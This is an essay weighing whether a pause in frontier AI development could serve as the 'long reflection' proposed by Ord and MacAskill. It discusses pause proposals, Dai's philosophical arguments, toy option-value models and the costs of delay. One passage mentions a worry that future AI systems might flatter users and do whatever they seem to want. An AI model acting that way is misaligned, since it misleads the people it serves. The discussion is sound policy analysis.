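# Would a Pause in Frontier AI Work as a Long Reflection?

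## What is a long reflection, and what is a frontier AI pause?

A long reflection is a proposed future period in which humanity works out what is of value before taking irreversible steps. It would begin only once the risk of catastrophe had become very low. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed the idea between 2018 and 2020. A frontier AI pause is a proposed near-term halt to training or developing AI systems more capable than today's best, usually with existing systems left in use. Researchers and campaigners have called for one in several forms since March 2023.

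People who call for a pause mostly want to avoid a disaster. Ord and MacAskill, who propose a long reflection, also worry that humanity might avoid every disaster and then commit itself to a future built on a moral mistake. Some supporters of a pause hope that the extra time would help with both problems. Whether it could depends on the details of the two proposals, and both are less well specified than their names suggest.

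### Ord's three phases

Ord set out the idea at length in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Ord recommends that humanity reach existential security, then hold a long reflection, and only then pursue its potential. In the passages of the book collected in *What is existential security*, he describes existential security as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". Getting there requires escaping the dangers of the next few decades and building safeguards against dangers that nobody has foreseen yet.

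Ord thinks zero risk is impossible, so he asks for a risk that keeps falling. If humanity got the risk down to 1% per century and held it there, it would survive another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead shrank by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of surviving every century would be 0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × …, or about 90.5% however long the series runs. This is because the falling risks add up to only ten percentage points, whereas a constant risk adds up without limit.

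The same arithmetic applies to the reflection itself, because humanity has to survive it. If the risk per century is *r*, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord put the risk for the present century at about one in six. If that rate persisted, humanity would have a 40% chance of completing a reflection of five centuries and roughly one chance in 80 million of completing one of 10,000 years. A 90% chance would require a risk of about 2% per century for the shorter reflection and about 0.1% for the longer. Ord does not give these last figures, but they follow from his reasoning. Choosing a length for the reflection therefore also means choosing a standard of safety.

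On this scheme, a pause in AI would be part of reaching security. Ord said in the same interview that the present generation can leave the question of an optimal world to the next one, but that it has to work on securing the future now. In the book, however, he allows that some ethical questions about the longterm future may be even more urgent than security, and says people should look for those and explore them while they work on security.

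In a 2020 interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord gave examples of what people might discuss during the reflection. If humanity could leave the Earth, it would have to decide how to govern a growing number of planets. If people could alter their bodies and minds, they would have to decide whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common. They might also want some kind of constitution to prevent war between civilisations that had gone separate ways. Ord pictures a public conversation that people join if they wish, while many others get on with their own projects.

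When Wiblin and colleagues interviewed Ord in 2020, Arden Koehler asked whether the long reflection might just look like politics, with the same tribalism. Ord conceded that present political discourse is very poor. He said the reflection would have to track the truth and reach a consensus that people in a thousand years could still accept, rather than a truce whose terms depend on who holds power today. He also granted that some disagreements may be intractable. Ord was describing what humanity would do if it acted as one coordinated agent, and he did not claim that it would act that way.

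### Ord's qualifications

Ord writes that life and progress in most areas would continue during the long reflection, in passages quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). He compares it to the Renaissance, a set of intellectual projects that ran for several centuries across many fields while people continued to farm, trade and raise children.

The ultimate aim of the long reflection is a final answer to the question of which future is best, but Ord thinks it is enough to be confident in the broad shape of the goal before each bold and potentially irreversible action. That makes the reflection something like a standing test for such actions. A decision to settle other galaxies would have to pass it, while most laws, inventions and business plans would not have to.

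The principle behind the test is to minimise lock-in, meaning choices or events that make important features of the future very hard to change later. Ord notes that applying this principle mechanically creates a problem, because deliberate human extinction is also an option, and keeping it open puts every other option at risk. He suggests making such options slow or difficult to choose, for instance by requiring a large supermajority, as constitutions do for amendments. In another passage that MichaelA quotes, Ord grants that a firm commitment to avoid existential catastrophe is itself a small lock-in, accepted to prevent much larger ones. Critics such as Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson object much more strongly to this tension, according to EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the idea.

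Enforcement is the weakest part of the account. A reader of MichaelA's post objected that somebody could always take an irreversible step alone, and that perhaps only a worldwide totalitarian government could prevent it. MichaelA replied that society would need to stop only actions that might still prove to be major, irreversible mistakes, a far smaller set than all actions with long-term effects. But he conceded that he knew of no detailed answer to how society would stop even those. He hoped that a humanity able to reach existential security would already have learned to restrain the most dangerous unilateral acts. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain how humanity would learn to do so.

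### MacAskill's version

MacAskill's account came first and is more extravagant. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (January 2018), he described a state in which humanity has brought extinction risks to basically zero and has vastly more intelligence and empirical knowledge than now. People would then spend tens of thousands of years treating the question of what is valuable as a research project, without moving to the stars or building civilisation in any one particular way. He imagined ten billion people debating the question for 10,000 years.

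Past moral errors motivate the long reflection. Aristotle devoted much of his life to ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill thinks it very likely that people today hold views just as bad without noticing. He defends its length by comparing it to choosing a career, which deserves at least a little thought before a person commits. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is one part in 100,000 of that time, the same share as about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

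MacAskill hoped that people with different values would converge on a common goal, and that in the meantime they could all support the prospect of a fair inquiry. If some disagreements could not be resolved, he suggested a compromise in which different parts of civilisation pursue different goods, such as art and flourishing in one place and pure bliss in another. He also wanted to leave the method of inquiry open, and thought humanity should commit early only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge, more empathy and better cooperation.

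Eight months later, MacAskill suggested that the reflection might last a million years. He said this in the interview published as Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), which MichaelA quotes at length. He also considered a scenario in which obedient AI systems run the economy and people tell them to figure out what is right and then do it. He called this reckless because it would close off humanity's options all at once, even though he is sympathetic to the view that moral questions have correct answers. He preferred that AI systems supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people keep making the judgements or hand that role over gradually, over a very long time.

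The proposed lengths therefore differ by a factor of several thousand. Ord guesses centuries or more, and told Wiblin and colleagues that the reflection could take as long as it needs to. The EA Forum entry also lists perhaps tens of thousands of years from the 2019 research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, thousands or millions of years from a 2019 essay by Wei Dai, and MacAskill's million. MacAskill bases his numbers on how much time the future holds, not on any estimate of how fast moral inquiry advances, so they show how long humanity could spend reflecting but give little indication of how long it would need. Ord's Renaissance comparison at least draws on how long large changes in thought have taken. The low end of the range, which matters most for judging a pause, is still centuries.

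### Viatopia

In January 2026, MacAskill published *Viatopia*, an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argued that society needs a goal for this transition and has none. He proposed "viatopia", an intermediate state in which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody can yet describe that future. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia could look like, and he now says it need not be the only one.

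MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism and with what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. Utopians design a perfect society and aim for it, and later generations have usually found the results appalling. Piecemeal engineers solve the most urgent problem and then move on to the next, which he thinks is inadequate when many huge problems arrive at once. A viatopian is like a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but can tell that an education will keep the choices open.

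MacAskill makes the idea more concrete by borrowing the term "primary goods" from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used it for things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that a society might have primary goods too. His candidates include material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to coordinate to avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that help a society steer: it keeps a wide range of futures possible, cultivates people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, arranges collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time, and is stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional.

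The change matters for a pause because it affects the timing. The long reflection of 2018 would come after existential security and, in MacAskill's telling, after a great deal of technology had been developed. Viatopia is a goal for decisions made during the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every domain. MacAskill asks whether society should accelerate AI to cure disease and create abundance, or slow down and invest in wisdom, security and coordination. He uses the question to show why some overall goal is necessary, and he doesn't answer it in the essay.

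### Five conditions

The five conditions below summarize Ord's and MacAskill's texts as a checklist that a real policy could pass or fail. Neither philosopher has written such a checklist, and neither is responsible for this one.

1. *Lasting safety.* Existential risk is low and stays low. Ord makes this the phase before the reflection, MacAskill asked in 2018 for risks of basically zero, and his 2026 list includes both very low catastrophic risk and stability.
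2. *No unexamined irreversible steps.* Ordinary life goes on, but nobody takes an action that could lock in large parts of the future until people are confident about its general direction.
3. *Enough time.* Centuries on Ord's guess, and far longer on MacAskill's.
4. *Broad and truth-seeking inquiry into values.* Many people can take part, and arguments prevail because they are good and not because powerful people back them.
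5. *Results that guide what is done next.* Ord's last phase consists of carrying out what the reflection recommends, and MacAskill wants decision-making processes that help people realise what they value.

Enormous technological power and greatly improved intelligence are deliberately left off the list. MacAskill's 2018 version assumes both, and a pause would hold back one of their likelier sources. But Ord does not make the reflection depend on them, and *Viatopia* lists technological capability as only one candidate good among several. Treating MacAskill's assumption as essential would give a quick argument that an AI pause cannot be a long reflection, whereas the five conditions leave that question open.

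### What the pause proposals ask for

A pause proposal has to specify what stops, for how long, and what test people must meet before work can resume (the exit condition). It may also specify how people should use the time. The public proposals would apply to the whole field, unlike the weeks-long training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in 2026.

The best-known call for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the letter collected more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. Its drafters wanted to pause work on large, opaque generative models, which only a few companies were building, rather than AI research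 in general.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a much longer halt. It is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff think building superintelligence soon would by default cause human extinction. It calls on governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand, and then to use it. A short pause would deal with immediate dangers, and a global moratorium would follow. The moratorium would cover deployment of frontier systems as well as development, so it goes further than most pause proposals. Narrow uses, such as AI for biology and medicine, would continue, and more uses would be allowed as understanding improved.

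In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. This prohibition would be narrower than a frontier pause, since a company could keep training more capable models up to whatever point counts as superintelligence.

| Proposal | Scope | Length | Stated use of the time | Exit condition |
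|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months | Protocols to make AI safer, more interpretable and more trustworthy | The six months end; more generally, confidence that effects will be positive and risks manageable |
| Long-term moratorium in Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | Development and deployment of frontier AI worldwide; some safe uses continue | As long as needed: years, decades or centuries | Mostly left for later; safety research and social adaptation as examples | Justified confidence that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe |
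| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Open-ended | None given | Broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for something milder in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). His three steps are outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. These steps would slow frontier development but would not by themselves stop it.

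The 2023 letter sets two different tests, a six-month period and confidence that the effects of powerful AI will be positive. That confidence might take decades to earn, and the letter does not explain what should happen if the six months end first. Barnett and Scher avoid this problem by setting no date. They expect reaching justified confidence to take years or decades of focused work, and they note that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap. Of the three proposals in the table, only theirs discusses a period as long as the shortest version of the long reflection.

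Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. They rate the risks of losing control of AI, misuse and war as low under a halt, but the risk of a bad lock-in as medium, partly because a halt needs central control over computing power, which an authoritarian government could abuse. The highest remaining risk is therefore one that a long reflection is meant to avoid.

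### Why experts signed in 2023

A signature on a pause letter is little evidence of what the signatory wants the time for. In the spring of 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some signatories. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 responses (about 26%) and interviewed 21 people; those without time for an interview could fill in a form. The respondents came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

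Almost none of these signatories had much hope, when they signed, that a six-month pause would happen. Several thought it was the wrong thing to ask for. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he disagreed with almost every line of the letter, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Most did not share the fear of an apocalypse expressed in the letter. They worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, concentrated power and developers' habit of releasing systems they do not understand.

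Struckman and Kupiec sort the reasons for signing into four groups: to slow development down, to give companies an excuse for caution, to push regulators into action, and to get the public's attention. None of the groups covers wanting time to settle what humanity values. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, came closest to that reason. He thought it wise to step back and give everybody a chance to breathe.

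This is thin evidence. The study was a course paper without peer review, and its authors acknowledge its very small sample and selection bias. It also dates from the first weeks after the letter, and people who support a pause in 2026 may have other reasons. Still, the interviewees read and approved how the paper presents them, and most of them used the letter to raise the alarm, even though one might expect them to take its purpose seriously.

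### Is any of the time meant for questions of value?

The pause proposals themselves call for hardly any reflection on values. The 2023 letter raised questions of value, among them whether people should automate away even the jobs they find fulfilling, but the task it set for the six months was technical, to develop a set of protocols for safer AI. Its test of "positive" effects assumes some view of what would be positive, and it provided no process for arriving at one.

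The Statement on Superintelligence comes closer, because its exit condition requires public buy-in, which a company or government could not secure with a safety proof alone. But the statement does not ask people to deliberate first, so they could consent after a good advertising campaign as easily as after long thought. Ord's standard is much higher, since it requires a consensus that would still hold in a thousand years.

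Barnett and Scher write that the question of what to do during a long moratorium "can mostly be pushed to the future". They expect that once the short pause has begun, there will be more political will and many more people to work on it. As examples of what a long moratorium could be used for, they mention an international scientific project to develop advanced AI slowly, and giving societies time to adapt to labour disruption and new weapons. But one of the roughly 400 research questions in their agenda follows the same order as Ord, since it is about how humanity might raise its intelligence, capabilities and wisdom to minimise existential risk first and realise a prosperous future afterwards. Their examples are improving human intelligence, emulating whole brains on computers, and building AI by safer methods. At least the first two would change what human beings are, so they are among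 the steps Ord wants people to think through before anyone takes them.

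## What is the case for using a pause to reflect?

People who draft pause proposals have written little about values, so the case for using a pause to reflect comes mostly from philosophers and from long discussions on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people debate existential risk. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. People today are probably making serious moral errors.
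2. Advanced AI may lock those errors in.
3. More time before then would expose some of them.
4. Delay therefore has option value: it lets people postpone a choice they can't undo while they may still learn something that changes it.

MacAskill draws the claim about moral error from Aristotle's defence of slavery. Factory farming is often suggested as a present-day error, but the argument doesn't depend on any particular example, and the worst error may be one that hardly anyone has thought of.

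Lock-in could happen in several ways. A government or company with far stronger AI than its rivals could permanently impose its own values. Developers could train AI systems on today's moral views and then give those systems so much responsibility that nobody can revise the views later. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who says people might settle space before they have reflected together. The distances between their civilisations could then make it much harder to coordinate on any moral priority.

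The claim that time would expose errors is less secure. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, so time alone is not enough. Whether organised deliberation does better is an empirical question that researchers have studied. Exposing errors also counts in favour of a pause only if people would otherwise have missed them until it was too late.

### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, thinks that building advanced AI safely depends on unanswered philosophical questions, and that their difficulty is "an additional reason to pause/stop AI". For example, people may need to understand consciousness to treat AI systems well, and may need a way to tell sound arguments from merely convincing ones to protect themselves from very persuasive AI systems. Dai calls the underlying problem metaphilosophy, the study of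 what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. He thinks solving it may take at least several decades, judging by the pace of comparable fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

Dai explains the slow progress by describing a philosophical problem as a tree of arguments, counterarguments and replies that grows exponentially. If every argument drew three replies, ten rounds of debate would produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, lines of argument. Nobody knows how much of the tree people must explore to solve a given problem. Philosophers who have read the same literature still disagree about what follows from it, and choosing which branches to explore also takes judgement.

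Dai finds it alarming that AI companies attempt this with almost no professional help. He could name only one philosopher, Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who worked on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) or closely with alignment researchers. He compares the situation to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists. He thinks it is worse in one respect, because engineers can at least learn settled physics, whereas ethics has no settled results. He concedes that companies may have a reason for keeping philosophers out, since he thinks professional oversight has gone badly in bioethics. He cites the ban during the COVID pandemic on trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

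The argument supports a long pause much better than a short one, because if the relevant questions take decades, most of them will still be open after two years. Dai accepts this and thinks people probably can't reduce some of the risks to an acceptable level without a pause of several decades. He still sees some use in a shorter pause, since people might make a little progress or at least become more interested in the problem before development resumed. But even decades may not be enough, since philosophers have worked on metaethics for much longer than that without agreeing.

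### Is time what humanity lacks?

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) complicates his own earlier case by criticizing both an AI pause and a long reflection. He asks what a pause is for and when it should end. The usual answer is that it gives people time to make AI safer, but he thinks the deeper problem is that humans aren't safe either and can't safely build or oversee powerful AI. He also objects that the name "long reflection" suggests humanity mainly lacks time to think. He proposes a long process of fixing human flaws, which might not succeed.

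Dai lists eight human flaws that look hard to fix even with help from AI or with higher human intelligence. He says people have no workable moral framework, because consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics all have serious problems. He also says they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad. One of his examples of overconfidence is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, whose founders meant to do as much good as possible with the profits. He thinks morality in practice is partly a status game that penalises careful thought, and that people want power and status far more than they admit when they discuss how to improve the future. He adds that people are easy to manipulate, don't understand the nature of philosophy well enough to know how to fix these flaws, and rush into partial solutions because they underestimate the whole problem.

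Dai's hope rests on the fact that humans have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long time. If society preserves the conditions for that progress and prevents anyone from gaining the power to derail it permanently, the improvement may continue. One commenter thought the progress was not mysterious, because machines made it easier to do without slaves and cameras made it more damaging for public figures to look cruel. If that is right, technology has driven moral progress, and halting one important technology might slow it. Another commenter thought that the status game may be useful because status motivates people to get things done, and that the real obstacle is humanity's inability to coordinate on a large scale.

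In a reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord endorses Dai's idea and regards it as part of the long reflection. He is more optimistic, because people made great moral progress over the last three thousand years, often in very difficult circumstances and with few people free to think about moral questions. Ideally, he would allow thousands more years. He has calculated that humanity could wait for up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of the future.

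Ord has also clarified that he meant the reflection to happen before anybody builds superintelligence, which *The Precipice* leaves somewhat open, and he believes MacAskill meant the same. In the meantime, people would use narrower, safer tools such as Wikipedia and theorem-proving software. A frontier AI pause therefore fits his version of the idea better than having superintelligent systems reflect on humanity's behalf.

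Ord and Dai still disagree about the order of events. Ord would deal with the current dangers and build good defences before reflecting. Dai suspects that existential security will be possible only once the correction is mostly complete, because until then people might end the process early out of collective overconfidence, or follow it to a wrong conclusion and get stuck there. Ord granted that removing every trap first and reflecting second is a simplification, but he expects the traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them.

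Dai's list is discouraging for a pause because the flaws that make people unsafe builders of AI would also impair their thinking while AI development was stopped. For example, people who overrate their own philosophy could spend a three-year pause becoming more certain of a wrong answer.

### Pause now or pause later?

In the EA Forum's 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, readers put questions to Fin Moorhouse, who had written two essays with MacAskill on improving the futures in which humanity survives. One reader asked about the timing of a pause. MacAskill prefers to pause later, once AI has reached roughly human level, while Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, wants to pause now. The reader sided with Elmore. He was almost certainly Dai, since he added in a follow-up that he had been warning for several years that AI might be unusually bad at philosophy.

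His argument was that many opportunities to improve the future arise early in the transition to advanced AI, while very few people are working on them. Each month without a pause therefore loses some opportunities for good. During a pause, people could:

- work on metaphilosophy, or on ways to improve the philosophical competence of AI systems;
- persuade AI companies to think about systems that are uncertain about morality and want to do what is right;
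- find ways to make such systems safer for humans;
- spread concern for the quality of the future, so that more people work on it when development resumes.

He thought this might decide whether the first human-level AI systems become competent and critical moral advisers, or flatter their users and do whatever those users seem to want.

The best-known reply came from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. He thought a pause would be much more useful for each of those tasks once AI could help with them, "plausibly by 10x". He would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He called all of this very tentative. He also said that a world about to pause would be better than the actual one, and that he supports efforts to bring a pause closer.

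Taken at face value, the factor of ten implies that waiting is better unless it reduces the chance of a pause to less than a tenth of its current level. But this assumes that society gets only one pause. The questioner asked why there could not be two, since a first pause might build the institutions and precedent for a second and give researchers time to make later AI systems better at philosophy. Davidson answered that he usually thinks of people as having a limited ability to pause, which makes sense if less responsible developers might catch up in the meantime. He agreed that a pause today might make another more likely, but said it could also do the opposite if people saw nothing concrete come of it. He thinks almost nothing useful would have come from a pause shortly after the release of GPT-4, which is roughly what the open letter of March 2023 requested. For the same total delay,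 he would also rather slow development down than stop it, because researchers could then work on alignment problems as they arise.

The disagreement about timing depends heavily on whether AI can help with moral philosophy. Davidson expects it to help more there than in science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. The questioner doubts this because AI training relies on large amounts of data or quick feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. He fears that later systems will speed up technology and persuasion much more than moral inquiry, or even set inquiry back by producing plausible bad arguments faster than people can check them. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, takes a middle position in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought. The blogger argues that useful AI philosophy is reasonably likely but not guaranteed, and that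 the largest obstacle is that nobody can generally verify the answers. That obstacle also makes it hard to tell when AI has become good enough for Davidson's later pause to begin.

### A simple model of option value

A small model can show how much the argument asks for. All the numbers in it are invented, and they serve only to show which assumptions matter. Suppose that a pause improves the future only by revealing a moral error that would otherwise become permanent. Its gain, as a share of everything the future could be worth, is then:

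*gain = chance that the default course is badly wrong × chance that the pause reveals it × chance that decision-makers act on it × share of value recovered*

Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having occurred. The second, for example, is the chance that the pause reveals an error if there is one. The table gives a cautious estimate, a hopeful estimate, and two cases in between that each change one number in the cautious estimate.

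| Estimate | Badly wrong | Pause reveals it | Decision-makers act | Value recovered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25% |
| Cautious, but more discovery | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| Cautious, but more action | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625% |
| Hopeful | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.75% |

If the delay reduces the future's value by 1%, the pause loses 0.75% overall on the cautious estimate and gains 2.75% on the hopeful one. A 1% loss could result from a ten-year pause if the world faces a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe from other sources and the pause doesn't reduce that risk.

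The difference comes entirely from the chances of discovery and action, since the other two numbers stay at 0.5. With those fixed, the pause breaks even when the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance of action equals 0.04. If there is a 20% chance that decision-makers act, the pause must have a 20% chance of revealing the error to break even. If it has only a 5% chance of revealing the error, there must be an 80% chance that they act.

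Pessimism about present values can't make up for low chances of discovering moral errors and acting on them. Even if the default course were certain to be badly wrong, and correcting it would recover everything, the cautious figures for discovery and action would give a gain of 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. People who argue for a reflective pause often dwell on how bad humanity's moral errors may be, but they would help their case more by explaining how people would find those errors during a pause and why anybody in power would listen.

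The model leaves out the main reason most people want a pause, which is to reduce the risk of an AI disaster. It also ignores the possibility that people's values get worse during the pause. Nobody has good estimates for the model's inputs. Jordan Arel circulated a draft on a closely related comparison, *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* (2025), and warned that he did not yet endorse any of its conclusions.

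It is also unclear how fast the gain grows with the length of the pause. In an exchange with Dai, MacAskill argued that the returns diminish quickly. He considered lengthening the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. If the value of extra time grows logarithmically, extending that period from six months to a year is worth as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier. He suspects that returns diminish even faster, because a problem can't be more than fully solved and a short delay already keeps people from being taken by surprise.

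Dai disagrees, partly because the future may go well only if several problems are all solved. In his example, the chance of solving one problem after *x* years is *f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10). That chance is 50% at the start, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. For four such independent problems, the chance of solving all of them is *f*⁴, which starts at about 6% and rises to 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty. The second decade now adds slightly more than the first, 27 percentage points against 25, although the third adds only 19. Dai says later years might also matter more because more intelligent generations could grow up during the pause, if people find ways to enhance human intelligence, and because humanity might at some point become wise enough to choose a good policy on AI.

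On Dai's formula, even a pause of a year or two would be useful. The chance of solving all four problems rises by about as many percentage points in the first decade as the chance of solving one. But a society that stops reflecting after two years would still have only about a 10% chance of having solved all four.

### Gloor's objection

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (last updated in 2021), Lukas Gloor, who writes about reducing future suffering, raised a serious difficulty for the option value argument for preventing extinction. Some effective altruists had argued that preventing extinction should come first, because humanity's descendants could then work out what is right and act on it. For instance, they could decide not to settle space if they concluded that it would cause too much suffering.

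*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Gloor's reply at length. He argues that this plan protects the future "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". If careful and altruistic people are in charge and willing to change course, most of the bad futures have already been averted. He expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return while compassionate people are not in control. In a passage quoted alongside his, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz similarly argue that indifferent or malicious agents would make worse decisions about space than people could make today, so leaving the decision to them has little value.

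The model above misses this problem because it multiplies averages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, two kinds of world are equally likely. In a careful world, the default course has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and decision-makers have an 80% chance of acting on what a pause reveals. In a reckless world, the figures are 90% and 5%. On average, the default course is badly wrong half the time and decision-makers act 42.5% of the time. With a 30% chance of discovery and half the value recovered, those averages give a gain of 3.2%. But decision-makers are likely to act only in the careful world, where there is probably little to correct, so calculating the gain for each world and then taking the average gives only 0.94%, which is less than the 1% cost.

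Gloor was objecting to the case for reducing extinction risk, and his objection applies less directly to an AI pause. Preventing extinction leaves later decisions to whoever happens to be in control. A pause would happen before AI had transferred control to anybody, and it would be meant to prevent the kind of accident that worries him. People could also use the pause to work on the worst outcomes first, which is close to what he recommends. Even so, he grants that option value has some force, because some risk remains after long reflection and people may learn things that change which risks look largest.

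These replies don't remove the correlation. Governments that can agree on a pause, keep to it and listen to moral arguments would probably have handled AI with some care anyway, while reckless governments are unlikely to do any of those things. The replies work best if a pause can also bind reckless actors, or if it changes who has influence afterwards. Otherwise, most of the value of reflecting during a pause would arise in worlds that were already safer.

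A reader of *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* went further than Gloor and doubted that reflection would help even with humans firmly in control. He wrote that option value is most attractive to a person whose own options stay open, and that humanity might choose the opposite of what he would. For example, many people believe in harsh retribution and might still believe in it after long thought. This is a problem for anyone who supports a reflective pause because they expect it to vindicate their own values.

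### The costs of delay

Critics of a pause think it would do far more harm than the 1% loss in the model, because people alive now would die waiting for technology that could have saved them. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) has made this argument on the EA Forum. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and expects advanced AI to be very good for people overall. He compares delaying it to delaying a cure for cancer from five years away to fifteen. He wrote that if a pause set major medical discoveries back by a decade, it could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people.

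That figure looks too high. About 60 million people die each year, so a decade's delay covers roughly 600 million deaths from all causes, and even very good medicine would not have prevented all of them from the first day. But a smaller number would still be a very large loss of life. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If AI would end most deaths, and only people alive today count, a pause would use up the model's 1% allowance in about sixteen months. The hopeful gain of 3.75% would offset five years of pause.

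The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out this way of thinking in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He takes a person-affecting stance, meaning he asks what timing would be best for people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ageing.

In his simplest model, he considers only whether launching superintelligence would increase life expectancy. If people can expect *L*₀ more years without it and *L*₁ if the launch goes well, and everybody dies if it goes wrong, launching increases life expectancy whenever the chance of disaster is below 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁. If superintelligence made the remaining lifespan 33 times longer, that threshold would be about 97%. He has denied that this makes a 97% risk acceptable, since the calculation leaves out how the benefits are distributed and the possibility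 that extra years are worth less to people who already have many. His further models allow for such complications, and for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous, and he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

For many of the values he tries, the best plan is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His view on timing is close to MacAskill and Davidson's, but his reasons are different. If about 0.75% of the people who stood to benefit would miss out because of a year's delay, the delay is worthwhile only while it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about that much. Safety research may well lower the risk fast enough once researchers have a dangerous system to study, and then become too slow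 as the easier problems run out.

The most direct reply is that people who don't exist yet also matter. If they count equally, the lost time itself matters very little, and nearly all the expected harm of waiting comes from whatever might destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom calculated two decades ago that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point, and Ord's upper limit of millions of years has a similar basis. Matthew Barnett knows this argument and rejects it, so his disagreement with Ord is mainly about whose interests count, and better forecasts of medical progress would not resolve it.

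Bostrom doesn't offer his paper as a complete answer either. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but set it aside because the text was already too long. According to a reply in the comments, he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is unpersuaded even as one of the existing people whose interests the paper considers. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

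The medical harm from a pause also depends on what else happens during it. Most proposals leave existing systems in use, and Barnett and Scher would let AI for biology and medicine continue even under a long moratorium. Bostrom describes a case in which age-related decline falls by 90% within five years without superintelligence. A fifty-year delay would then lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would at present. On his person-affecting terms, a society that wanted a long reflection would therefore have a strong reason to work on ageing first.

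If governments impose a pause for safety reasons, they will have already accepted most of these downsides. Reflecting during the pause would then take only money and attention, and even the cautious gain of 0.25% would easily justify it. The 1% test applies only to a pause that people begin or extend in order to reflect.

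## Which conditions of a long reflection would a pause meet?

Whether a pause would resemble a long reflection depends first on how safe the world is during it, which irreversible steps people still take, and how long it lasts.

### Lasting safety

Existential security covers all existential risks together, and a pause in AI addresses only one of them. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* suggest how much risk would remain. He puts the risk this century from unaligned AI at about one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30, from unforeseen dangers at one in 30, and from a mixed group of other human-made causes at one in 50. He puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about one in 1,000 each.

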